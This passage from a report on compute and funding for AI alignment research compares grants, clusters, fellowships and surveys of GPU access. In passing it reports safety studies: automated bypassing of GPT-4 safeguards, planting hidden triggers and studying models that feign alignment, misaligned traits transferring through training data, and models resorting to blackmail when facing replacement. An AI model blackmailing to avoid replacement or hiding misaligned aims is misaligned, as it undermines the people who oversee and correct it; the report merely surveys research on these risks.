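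Two projects at Stanford also appear to be largely theoretical. Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to the university's department of management science and engineering. John Duchi leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences. That project may require some experiments, but its central question is statistical.

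Other projects could use far more. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Training can end in many solutions that perform about equally well, and researchers can't easily predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. If it does, researchers could perhaps steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

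The team plans to test the method "at meaningful scale", and the cost depends enormously on how large that is. If it compares the new optimiser with a standard one, using three seeds for each, the six runs would take about 500 GPU-hours with a 1-billion-parameter model and 20 billion tokens, worth £2,300 in AWS credits. With the 7-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens, they would take 177,000 GPU-hours, worth £790,000, or 16% of all the credits. The smaller comparison would show whether the method works at all, but a developer would want to see results from the larger one before risking an expensive training run on the method.

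Scientist AI, a project at the non-profit LawZero, may also need substantial computing. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or have hidden aims. The system also tracks where its web data came from and how far to trust it, which helps it separate facts from opinions. Labelling a full pre-training dataset this way could take a lot of computing. The simpler filter in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2,900 GPU-hours.

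LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The board advises on the fund's research focus, while a separate panel and selection board assess proposals. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest throughout the assessment.

Two of these five projects seem likely to need large amounts of computing. Five projects are too few to reliably estimate the share among all 60, particularly as the institute and a university chose which ones to publicise. The institute's announcement doesn't give the amount of computing for any project. Still, the range of subjects suggests that many of the teams need salaries and time to work on alignment more than they need GPUs.

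### What happened to the second round

The AI Security Institute said in February 2026 that applications for another round would open in the summer, and according to its website it still expected this in March. By mid-August, the institute had said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer further academic grants.

The institute doesn't explain the change on its website. The first round may have used most of the money, which would fit the later statement that the 60 or so projects received over £27 million. The institute may also have changed its priorities or lacked the staff to handle another 800 applications.

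The change is a serious problem for unsuccessful applicants who were counting on revising their proposals and applying again, as the institute had told them they could. Companies and independent researchers will lose an unusually accessible source of support if the new grants are only for academics. Teams from the first round also face a gap in funding. A six-month project that began in early 2026 could have finished by August, when its researchers might have wanted money to test their idea on a larger model.

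The AI Security Institute's earlier, narrower Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and non-profits, according to the institute's *Grants*. It provided computing only case by case. A team that received the maximum and spent a sixth of it on AWS would get about 7,500 GPU-hours, half of what one *Deep Ignorance* model needed.

### Companies as donors

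The Alignment Project depends partly on money from companies whose products its researchers may criticise. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the project's £27 million, which would pay for 12 projects at an average of £450,000 each. The institute's announcement doesn't list the other partners' shares, so readers can't tell how much of the money is public.

OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its donation does not influence how the fund selects projects. That is plausible for the first round, because experts had already reviewed the proposals when the company joined. But the fund's rules allow each partner to score applications by its own criteria, so a company could have more influence in future.

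Control over publication could be a bigger problem. The AI Security Institute says it will decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the type of project and which partner pays for it. Some findings are too dangerous to publish straight away, but a company might also want to delay a finding that its model deceives overseers, especially just before a release. The researchers would find it hard to object if that company also supplied the computing credits for their next experiment.

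The donors may also affect which questions outsiders can study. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while independent teams can explore ideas outside any one company's plans. This division of labour is sensible in some ways, but if outsiders do only the theory, it will mainly be the companies that judge whether safety methods work on their own models. A donor that prefers this arrangement has little reason to pay for large independent experiments.

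Refusing the companies' help would mean fewer projects and less computing, and governments might not replace either. The risk from accepting it varies a great deal. It is hard to see how Amazon could benefit from distorting a mathematical model of misalignment, and a government institute acts as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. The fund has 16 backers and could probably continue if any one of them left.

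The case for company money is weakest when researchers want to test a donor's model. Public grants and computers would be safer for that work. For other work, the fund could reduce the risk at almost no cost by publishing what each partner contributes and giving every team the same right to publish its results.

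## What do charities and AI companies offer, and on what terms?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a free computing cluster only for machine learning safety research. It has 256 A100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, in 32 machines on Oracle's cloud, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. The machines can exchange data at 1,600 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending the 14 gigabytes that the *Deep Ignorance* GPUs had to combine at each step would take less than a tenth of a second, compared with nearly two minutes on an ordinary office network.

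If an A100 is about half as fast as an H100, as one NAIRR team found, the cluster is equivalent to 128 H100s. It could deliver about 1.1 million H100-hours a year, worth $3.1 million at $2.75 per hour. It could pre-train the 7-billion-parameter example in about ten days, but the 70-billion-parameter one would take almost four years.

The Center for AI Safety says the cluster supports about 20 research labs. If they shared it equally, each lab would get up to 56,000 H100-hours a year. If a team with the largest NSF safety award spent a sixth of its research money on compute, it could buy slightly more than that in total over four years.

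### How CAIS shares its machines

A lead researcher applies with a specific project and can initially add up to four collaborators. Approved projects have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, so applicants don't have to justify a detailed estimate of their usage, as they do at NAIRR. Access is reviewed in February, June and October, just after the deadlines of major AI conferences. Researchers can request access for one or two of the four-month periods between reviews, then apply for an extension. Trainees and other early-career researchers usually get access to only some of the machines.

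The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) rations compute mainly through scheduling software, which ranks jobs by their size, how long they have waited and how much compute the group has already used. Jobs that need many GPUs get lower priority, and a group that requests more GPUs than it needs will wait longer next time. No job can run for more than 48 hours without permission from CAIS staff, who can also move a job up the queue. CAIS warns that reserving GPUs may be impossible before conference deadlines.

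Even a team using the whole cluster for 48 hours would get only about 6,100 H100-hours, or 39% of what one *Deep Ignorance* model needed. The team could save its progress and continue in further jobs, but each would have to wait in the queue. The rules therefore favour many small experiments over one large one. That is reasonable, because 20 labs share the machines and a five-day run on every GPU would stop everyone else's work.

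Storage can also be a constraint. Each user gets 500 gigabytes by default, enough to hold the activations from every layer of a *Deep Ignorance* model for about 2 million tokens. The earlier sparse autoencoder example used a billion tokens. Users can apply for more space and usually get an answer within three days.

CAIS excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, even if it also makes the model safer. A reason for this rule comes from CAIS researchers, who found in 2024 that scores on most language model benchmarks, including many meant to measure safety, correlated closely with general capabilities and training compute (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #45*, 2024). The boundary is still hard to draw, since a method that makes a model better at following instructions could count as safety or capabilities work.

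By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them published that year. If the machines had been busy all year, that year's papers would have used an average of about 14,600 H100-hours each, or $40,000 at late-2026 prices. The true average is probably lower, because clusters are rarely full. One group using the cluster showed how to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems automatically, and another built a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether an AI system deceives people or seeks power. A third found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A. The Center for AI Safety also counts more than 4,000 citations, which are good evidence that other researchers noticed the work but weaker evidence that it made models safer.

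New applicants have had trouble getting access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster. The online form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed in both April and November 2025. On it, CAIS described applications as primarily for professors because of limited capacity. In September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from the charity Schmidt Sciences.

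### Charitable grants for computing

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a 2025 call for proposals. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, according to the *Request for Proposals*. Applicants could ask for salaries and computing together, or only for research expenses such as cloud machines and API use. Graduate students could also apply, for example to get more computing for an ambitious project.

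The process was quick for a grant of this size. Applicants wrote 300 words about their idea and could expect a reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal, and sooner for some requests that covered only expenses. By comparison, at least two of the NSF safety projects that applied by January 2024 did not start until October.

Open Philanthropy also limited indirect costs to 10% of direct research costs. An $800,000 grant under that limit leaves about $727,000 for research, compared with $516,000 at the 55% rate assumed earlier for an NSF award. The difference would pay for 77,000 H100-hours. A university may dislike the limit because it still has to pay for buildings and administration, so Open Philanthropy offered to structure some grants as gifts where a university waives indirect costs on donations.

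Even the largest of these grants, at $5 million, couldn't pay for the largest experiments. After indirect costs, it would rent about 1.65 million H100-hours, or 38% of what the 70-billion-parameter run needs. The whole $40 million would cover about three such runs, with nothing left for salaries.

Many of the topics that Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund need much less compute. For example, researchers can fine-tune an existing model to plant hidden triggers and test whether standard safety training removes them, or to study models that pretend to be aligned during training. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for proposals to design more transparent language models, which would require pre-training, though cost may not have been the reason.

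The call closed in April 2025, with a grace period for late proposals. Coefficient Giving has since run a call on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, according to *Request for Proposals: AI Governance*. Its technical safety team also handles proposals that arrive outside any call, and planned to have trainees help write a future one, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's description of a mentoring placement with the team. Researchers may therefore not have to wait for the next call.

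Schmidt Sciences offered similar sums in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, which was open to universities, national laboratories and non-profits anywhere in the world. Applicants could request up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and possibly more, for projects of one to three years. They could request money for computing or time on the charity's own machines. Successful teams could also get API credits and help from software engineers. The call again limited indirect costs to 10%. Applications were due by 17 May, with decisions expected in the summer.

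Schmidt Sciences said it preferred collaborations between several labs and expected to support shared computing. An altered 7-billion-parameter model and its control cost about $162,000 to pre-train, so ten groups studying the same pair could each pay about $16,000. They would have to agree on the alteration beforehand, which might be harder than paying for it.

Schmidt Sciences ran at least two narrower calls with deadlines or awards in 2026. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability methods that detect and reduce deception, with the same choice between money and computing time. The other call, on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents, offered up to $1 million and closed on 8 August, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, ARIA and the Cooperative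 AI Foundation co-funded that call.

A Schmidt grant can bring money, time on the charity's machines and a chance to apply for the CAIS cluster. This is convenient for the winners, but it makes one charity's judgement unusually important, because a team that Schmidt Sciences turns down may miss all three.

Open Philanthropy also pointed applicants to smaller sources, such as the Foresight Institute's AI grants and SafeBench, a CAIS competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences supported the competition. A prize can repay computing costs, but only for winners, after they have done the work.

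### Company credits and fellowships

Anthropic and OpenAI both give outside researchers API credits, and both run fellowships that include support for computing.

| Programme | Support | When the company decides | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic credits | $1,000, rarely more | Monthly | Public models | No condition listed |
| OpenAI credits | Up to $1,000, valid for a year | Quarterly | Public models | Sharing and publication policy |
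| Anthropic fellowship | Stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing, for four months | Several intakes a year | Mainly open-weight models and public APIs | A public result, such as a paper, is the aim |
| OpenAI fellowship | Stipend, computing support and API credits, for about five months | By 25 July 2026 for the first group | No internal systems | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |

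At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens. That would cover 50,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, enough for a good study of whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. But it would cover only 100 attempts at a programming task that takes a million tokens per attempt, barely enough for a pilot study.

Anthropic receives thousands of applications for credits a month and does not explain rejections, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). OpenAI accepts applications only from people affiliated with a research organisation and from non-profits that do research, and issues credits four to six weeks after each quarterly review, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. A researcher who just misses a review could wait more than four months for $1,000 in credits.

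The usage rules may be a bigger obstacle than the amount offered. Both companies hold grant recipients to the same usage policies as other customers, although research on bypassing safeguards can involve asking for forbidden material. Anthropic may act against an account when too many of its prompts break the rules. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. Others can apply to a separate programme that rewards people for finding ways past the safeguards. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. These policies protect the public from people who falsely claim to be researchers, but they make some safety tests easier for people with contacts at Anthropic.

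API credits don't give access to a model's weights, activations or training data. OpenAI lists interpretability, including how models work mechanistically, among the subjects it wants to support, but its credits only cover ordinary use of its public models. Anthropic's credits don't cover fine-tuning, and the company reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners. In special cases, it lets researchers pay for access to certain retired models, which helps them repeat older experiments.

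Fellowships provide far more computing. An Anthropic fellow can spend $15,000 a month, or $60,000 over four months, which buys about 22,000 H100-hours. The NSF Foundation team in the earlier example had about $2,400 a month for computing. A fellow could fine-tune models hundreds of times or pre-train one *Deep Ignorance* model, but could not afford to pre-train a control model as well.

Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its programme since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. If each of 200 fellows had received $60,000 for computing, the total would be $12 million, slightly more than NSF gave the 11 projects in its first safety round. Fellows also receive $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over the four months, so computing makes up nearly half of the combined amount. They don't need a doctorate or previous machine learning research, but they must have permission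 to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic does not sponsor visas.

Some of the work has been important for alignment. In one project, fellows used a teacher model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, though the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way even when the data was strictly filtered, but only if teacher and student shared the same base model. Developers who train new models on text from older ones therefore risk passing on misaligned behaviour.

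OpenAI's fellowship is newer and smaller in scope. OpenAI (2026) calls it a pilot, with the first group working from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that Google and its DeepMind unit place student researchers and fellows on their own teams for several months, while Microsoft and Meta fund academic partnerships, grants and residencies. Many of these programmes cover AI research in general or "responsible AI", so only some places go to alignment researchers.

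Companies also donate cloud computing to government programmes, which choose who gets it. Amazon does this for the Alignment Project and Voltage Park for NAIRR.

### Promises of computing for companies' own safety teams

Safety researchers inside AI companies also have to compete for compute. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, whose task was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people.

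The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing, on its oldest hardware.

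The pledge's vagueness was part of the problem. Quartz reported that, according to one person who spoke to Fortune, OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. But if the 1% to 2% is a share of the same total as the pledge, the team received at most two-fifths of even 5% a year. These accounts come mainly from unnamed people, some of whom may have been angry with the company, but they are fairly consistent with each other. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz.

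The pledge would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs when it makes such a pledge and doubles that number every year. A fixed 20,000 GPUs for safety is 20% of the total at first but 2.5% after three years. On the less generous reading, 5,000 GPUs would fall from 5% to 0.6%.

Setting safety funding as a share of current spending avoids this, because the amount rises with the budget. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

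However, a company that commits a share of its budget to safety could spend most of the money on salaries rather than computing. It could also relabel ordinary product work as safety. CAIS found that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capabilities, which suggests that relabelling would be easy, even without bad faith. Outsiders could check a promise of computing more easily if the company reported GPU-hours by project and fixed its definition of safety work in advance.

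OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since made a much looser promise, too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has broken it. According to Tech Brew, he told The New Yorker that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### When company support is worth the conflict of interest

A researcher who finds a serious fault in a company's model may harm the company that paid for the work. This conflict of interest is mild for API credits, since $1,000 is too little for a career to depend on, although a researcher who fears losing their account may avoid certain tests.

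Fellowships create a stronger conflict of interest. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects and the company sets the priorities, so a fellow is less likely to pursue a question Anthropic would prefer to avoid. More than 35% of past fellows later worked there full-time. A fellow who wants a job has a reason to avoid embarrassing a possible employer, even without pressure. Hiring good safety researchers is useful, but it also leaves fewer people outside the company who can check its claims.

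Some evidence suggests that fellows can still publish unwelcome results. One group put 16 leading models in simulated offices where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Anthropic now advertises this work to applicants, although the results reflect badly on the industry. But Anthropic chose which examples to advertise, and outsiders don't know how many projects fellows dropped or never suggested.

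The best argument for accepting help from AI companies is that only they can provide some kinds of access, such as access to a closed model's activations or to an unreleased version for testing. Researchers who refused it would often be unable to do the research.

The argument is much weaker for the programmes in the table. They mostly pay for open-weight models, rented machines and public APIs, which a researcher could also buy with a charity's money. The 2025 Open Philanthropy call would have covered the same API costs without letting the model's owner choose the recipients. The fellowships do offer mentors who know the most capable models well, and a beginner may learn more from four months with them than from a larger budget. An experienced researcher who wants to test a company's safeguards would probably gain more from an exemption to its usage policy than from another $1,000, but at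 Anthropic the main way to get an exemption is through an employee.

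## Who still cannot get enough computing, and why?

The typical academic in the April 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could use four GPUs for only a few days per experiment. Better-equipped researchers could use four GPUs for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Among respondents, 85% had no cloud computing budget, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower.

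The team heard from only 50 people, whom it found through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. About 60% were doctoral students. Researchers unhappy with their machines may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

An older survey shows how uneven access to GPUs can be. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) questioned 312 natural language processing researchers in July 2021. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had 86% of all the GPUs, an average of about 640 each, while 88% of respondents together had less than 10%, or about five each. More than half of the participants had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked computing.

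Lee and colleagues did not find a statistically significant gap between academia and industry. Most of the inequality came from a few people with very large clusters, and some of them may have counted the same shared machines.

### More recent evidence

Both surveys are out of date, but newer studies give similar numbers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 lead authors of papers on large general-purpose models. Most projects used one to eight GPUs. The median was four among papers accepted at leading conferences from 2022 to 2024.

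Published papers tend to understate the computing behind them. Hao and colleagues could compare an author's own account with the paper in 140 cases. In 46% of them, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some authors had not counted the GPUs used for experiments that didn't make it into the final version.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three language conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The median paper's largest set of GPUs had a combined peak speed of 1,248 trillion FLOP per second, about the same as four A100s and nearly 14 times the 2020 figure. The increase came mainly from researchers moving to newer chips and to machines with three to eight GPUs, while very large clusters remained rare.

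These papers describe only finished research, so they provide little evidence about the experiments that people gave up. None of the studies reports results for alignment researchers separately. Alignment researchers may have better access to computing than other academics, because charities run programmes specifically for them, or worse access, because more of them may work outside universities.

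### Do researchers think they lack computing?

A larger survey casts some doubt on whether most AI researchers mainly need computing. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. If their project's budget doubled, 52% would spend first on hiring more people and only about a fifth on computing. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing, and 43% had never rejected a project because of computing.

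Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most demanding projects, though the academics may have used slower chips. People who already used a lot of computing were more worried than others about not having enough.

But 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because of insufficient computing. One of the researchers told AIhub, a news site, that academics with little computing had already settled into subfields and projects that need less. Someone who has never considered pre-training a model won't report having rejected the idea. The survey also took place before ChatGPT appeared, when far fewer academics worked on large language models. The survey is good evidence that many researchers can do their current work with the computing they have, but weaker evidence about what they would choose to work on with more.

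### Who uses the national machines

From 2014 to 2023, people at R1 universities, the American universities with the highest level of research activity, made up 70.8% of the users of NSF's shared national machines and used 77.3% of the computing (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*).

Much of this concentration reflects where research happens. *Stony the Road We Trod*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that universities outside the R1 category received 25% of federal research spending in 2023, which leaves 75% for the R1s. The R1 share of computing on the national machines rises to about 84% if we exclude users at government laboratories, companies and other organisations outside the classification. Computing therefore seems somewhat more concentrated than research money, although the two figures cover different periods.

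White and colleagues found that about 10% of users in the national system consumed 90% of the computing between September 2022 and December 2023. This partly reflects different needs, since some projects require enormous simulations while many users run only a few small jobs. The figures cover every field of science, and GPU jobs were still a small part of the total, so AI research could have a different pattern.

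Resources also differ between states. Allen and Taufer looked at computing research at R1 universities in states covered by EPSCoR, an NSF programme for places that have historically received little federal research money. The median university there spent $6.1 million in fiscal 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. They think researchers in these states may find it easier to join a large project as partners than to lead one, since a leader often needs machines and administrative staff that their universities are still acquiring.

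CSET, the Georgetown University research centre behind the 2022 survey, warns that providing large-scale computing may worsen existing inequalities. The heaviest users are the most eager for more, and they know how to apply and have software ready to run. A funder that wanted to reach new users would probably have to reserve some computing capacity for them.

### What four GPUs can do

Academics can do more pre-training on small machines than many of them assume. Khandelwal and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, an openly available model with a billion parameters, whose developers originally trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. With the best settings the team found, four A100s could do the same training in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, a little over a third of the original. The team extrapolated this estimate from a few timed training steps, so a full run with failures and interruptions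 would take longer.

Training the same model on a single H100 would take 34 days, or about 820 GPU-hours, and cost $2,200 at the late-2026 price of $2.75 per GPU-hour. A researcher with four A100s could train an altered version and a control in 36 days, which is enough to test, for example, how a change in the training data affects a small model's behaviour.

The time needed rises quickly with the size of the model, as Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates for the Pythia family show.

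| Parameters | Days on four A100s | Days for an altered model and a control |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 6 |
| 410 million | 12 | 24 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 36 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 142 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 340 |

The typical respondent could only keep four GPUs for days, so many could not train even the billion-parameter model. Only 17% of respondents ran pre-training experiments on models with fewer than a billion parameters, while 70% to 80% used GPUs for work such as fine-tuning and inference. The result is encouraging only for questions that researchers can answer with small models.

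### Barriers that money would mostly remove

Eligibility rules, such as those of NAIRR and Anthropic's fellowship, exclude independent researchers or people in certain countries. Location also affects what a university can offer. A respondent in Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East, while another expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s. Lee and colleagues received no responses from Africa, so surveys may miss the researchers with the least computing.

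Money would solve most of this problem because cloud companies don't require customers to work at a university. But a funder has to be willing to pay an individual or find an organisation to manage the grant. Money would not help in countries where US rules restrict access to advanced chips.

Award size mainly limits teams that want to pre-train models or use reinforcement learning on large ones. A team that fine-tunes existing models will usually run out of time before it spends a $1 million grant. Larger awards would remove this limit, but if the total budget stays the same, other teams would get less money.

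Queues and job limits are hardest on students with a deadline and on teams whose training runs last for weeks. In the 2024 survey, one respondent reported waits of up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer near deadlines. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) reports that demand is rising, largely because of AI, and increasingly exceeds what traditional campus systems can supply. ACCESS reports a 900% increase in AI-related project activity on the national machines.

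More GPUs would shorten the queues, but a university that bought enough for the week before a major conference would leave many of them idle for the rest of the year. Renting extra machines for the weeks before conferences may be cheaper. According to Gil and Jha, some groups that share a cluster have solved the problem at no cost by agreeing in advance whose work gets priority before each deadline.

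### Barriers that remain when there is more money

Getting access to NAIRR can take up to 112 days, while the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days. A team that waited for NAIRR before starting could therefore lose almost as much time as a typical project takes.

Applying is hardest for academics who teach a lot and have no staff to help with proposals. Allen and Taufer cite the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which offered $293 million for AI in science in March 2026 and set the first deadline about six weeks later. A university with an experienced grants office and existing partners could respond much more easily than a small college. According to Gil and Jha, many AI researchers don't know that the national machines exist, and others are uncomfortable competing for time on them.

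To shorten applications, funders have to change the application process, as ACCESS has done for small requests. A bigger budget doesn't do this, and it may attract more applicants. Large requests need more scrutiny, but a funder could let a team start on a small allocation while reviewers consider the rest of the request.

Lack of engineering help mostly affects small groups, where a student may be the only person who knows how the software works. Training Pythia-1B on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings, compared with 18 days with better ones. The better settings would therefore save as much time as adding five A100s. An engineer who achieved the same improvement for a team with a $161,000 computing budget would add the equivalent of another $206,000.

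Even with the money to hire such an engineer, a university has to find one and compete with company salaries. A small team may need help for only a few weeks a year, so shared engineers at a computing centre would suit it better than a full-time employee. Khandelwal and colleagues have also made their software for finding good settings available for free. But Gil and Jha report that moving a project from a laboratory's own machines to a national system takes so much learning that many groups don't consider it worthwhile.

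Money helps least with access to the internals of the strongest models, because that access depends on the companies' permission. Even outside testers invited by a company may not get enough access to do the job well. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its request limit, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have.

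Those testers would face the same limits even with a thousand idle GPUs. Axios also reports that tests of models' security skills are becoming too expensive as they grow larger, which a grant could help with. Academic research also depends heavily on companies continuing to publish open-weight models. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models were the most common choice in the papers they examined.

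### An independent researcher who needs 30,000 GPU-hours

Suppose an American researcher with no employer wants 30,000 H100-hours. She plans to pre-train two 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each, one with altered data and the other as an otherwise identical control. The formula gives about 29,000 GPU-hours for both, which leaves little room for failed runs. The 30,000 hours would cost $82,500 at $2.75 per hour, or $179,000 at Amazon's price.

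The NSF safety programme, now closed, would have rejected an application from an individual researcher. Even if she had joined a university team with the largest award, her experiment would have used about half of a typical computing budget.

NAIRR suits the size of her request better. The five NSF systems with H100-class chips could provide 11.9 million GPU-hours a year, and she needs 0.25% of that. But she can't apply from a personal email address, so she first has to persuade an eligible organisation to take her on. If one agrees, she could get a small ACCESS allocation, measure how fast her code runs and then submit a full NAIRR request. The process might take five months. Reviewers would also look for evidence that she had worked at a similar scale.

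The other public American programmes don't suit her. INCITE is for much larger jobs, the National Deep Inference Fabric doesn't help with training new models, and a regional hub might help only if she joined one of its member universities.

The Alignment Project came closest to what she needs, because it usually found host organisations for independent researchers. Her experiment would have used about £134,000 of the £5 million in Amazon credits, less than 3%. But a similar round is unlikely in 2026, and the grants the AI Security Institute still plans to offer are for academics.

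In theory, she could also train both models on the Center for AI Safety's cluster. Using a quarter of its GPUs, the work would take about 39 days, split into 20 jobs because each job is limited to 48 hours. But in September 2025 new outside applicants needed a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a charity whose 2026 call was open only to institutions.

Coefficient Giving is probably her best chance of a grant. Her $82,500 is near the bottom of the range in its 2025 call, and she could still send a proposal even though the call has closed. She would need to convince its staff that she could manage the project without a university's support.

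AI companies can offer her part of what she needs. She can't use their API credits to train a model. An Anthropic fellowship includes $60,000 for computing, which would pay for the altered model but not the control. She could avoid training a control by using a published model instead, provided its developers had released the training data and settings. For the fellowship, she would also need a mentor at Anthropic who wanted to supervise this project.

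If she had the money, she could rent the machines without asking any of these organisations. Buying would be slower, because two H100s, which cost about $60,000 in 2024 according to Khandelwal and colleagues, would need more than 20 months to provide 30,000 GPU-hours. For now, she has to persuade a charity to fund her, get a fellowship and shrink the experiment, or find an institution that will take her on.

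### What the largest awards could pay for

The table below converts cash awards into GPU-hours at $2.75 per H100-hour, after deducting indirect costs of 55% for NSF and 10% for the two charities. The first column of GPU-hours shows what a team could buy if it spent everything on computing, leaving nothing for salaries. The second shows what it could buy if it spent a sixth.

Some programmes don't have a clear maximum. The NAIRR figure comes from a request rated as excellent in the programme's guide for applicants, the INCITE figure from one 2026 award, and the Center for AI Safety figure from dividing its cluster equally among 20 labs. ACCESS is missing because it gives out credits, which each computing centre converts to machine time at its own rate. None of these awards would cover the 70-billion-parameter pre-training run.

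| Programme | Largest award or example | GPU-hours, all on computing | GPU-hours, one-sixth on computing | Largest example experiment if all goes on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $1.5 million | 352,000 | 59,000 | Nine 7-billion-parameter pre-training runs |
| Alignment Project | £1 million, plus credits | 487,000, plus credits | 81,000, plus credits | Nine 7-billion-parameter runs, plus failed and trial runs |
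| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | $5 million | 1.65 million | 275,000 | The same nine-run project, four times |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | $5 million, possibly more | 1.65 million | 275,000 | The same nine-run project, four times |
| INCITE | 470,000 node-hours on Frontier | 730,000 | Not applicable | The same nine-run project, twice |
| NAIRR pilot | 50,000 A100-hours | 25,000 | Not applicable | One *Deep Ignorance* model |
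| Center for AI Safety cluster | One lab's equal share for a year | 56,000 | Not applicable | One reinforcement learning run on a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Anthropic fellowship | $60,000 for computing | 22,000 | Not applicable | One *Deep Ignorance* model |
| Anthropic or OpenAI credits | $1,000 | None, API use only | Not applicable | An evaluation with 50,000 answers of 2,000 tokens |

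## Would more computing produce more alignment progress?

The largest charitable grants in the table were about $5 million. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thinks funders should offer twenty times as much. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he argues that very powerful AI may be only a few years away and that funders should take this possibility seriously. He suggests spending $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two or three years. He doesn't think higher salaries and faster-growing organisations would use enough of the money, so he proposes also paying for AI agents that do safety research.

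Hobbhahn says funders have spent far too little over the past five years and have been far too conservative. He thinks people with very ambitious projects therefore don't consider asking for $100 million. He wants funders to make a public commitment, partly to attract founders who could otherwise start an ordinary company.

Funding is growing quickly. The funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public figures and best guesses, gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These figures include some double counting. The expected 2026 total is near the bottom of Hobbhahn's range. A $100 million grant would have been 18% of the 2025 total but would be less than 6% of the 2026 total.

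### How the grants would work

Hobbhahn would release the money in stages. A team would first have to show that its method makes AI measurably safer as spending rises, and would get more only if the trend continued.

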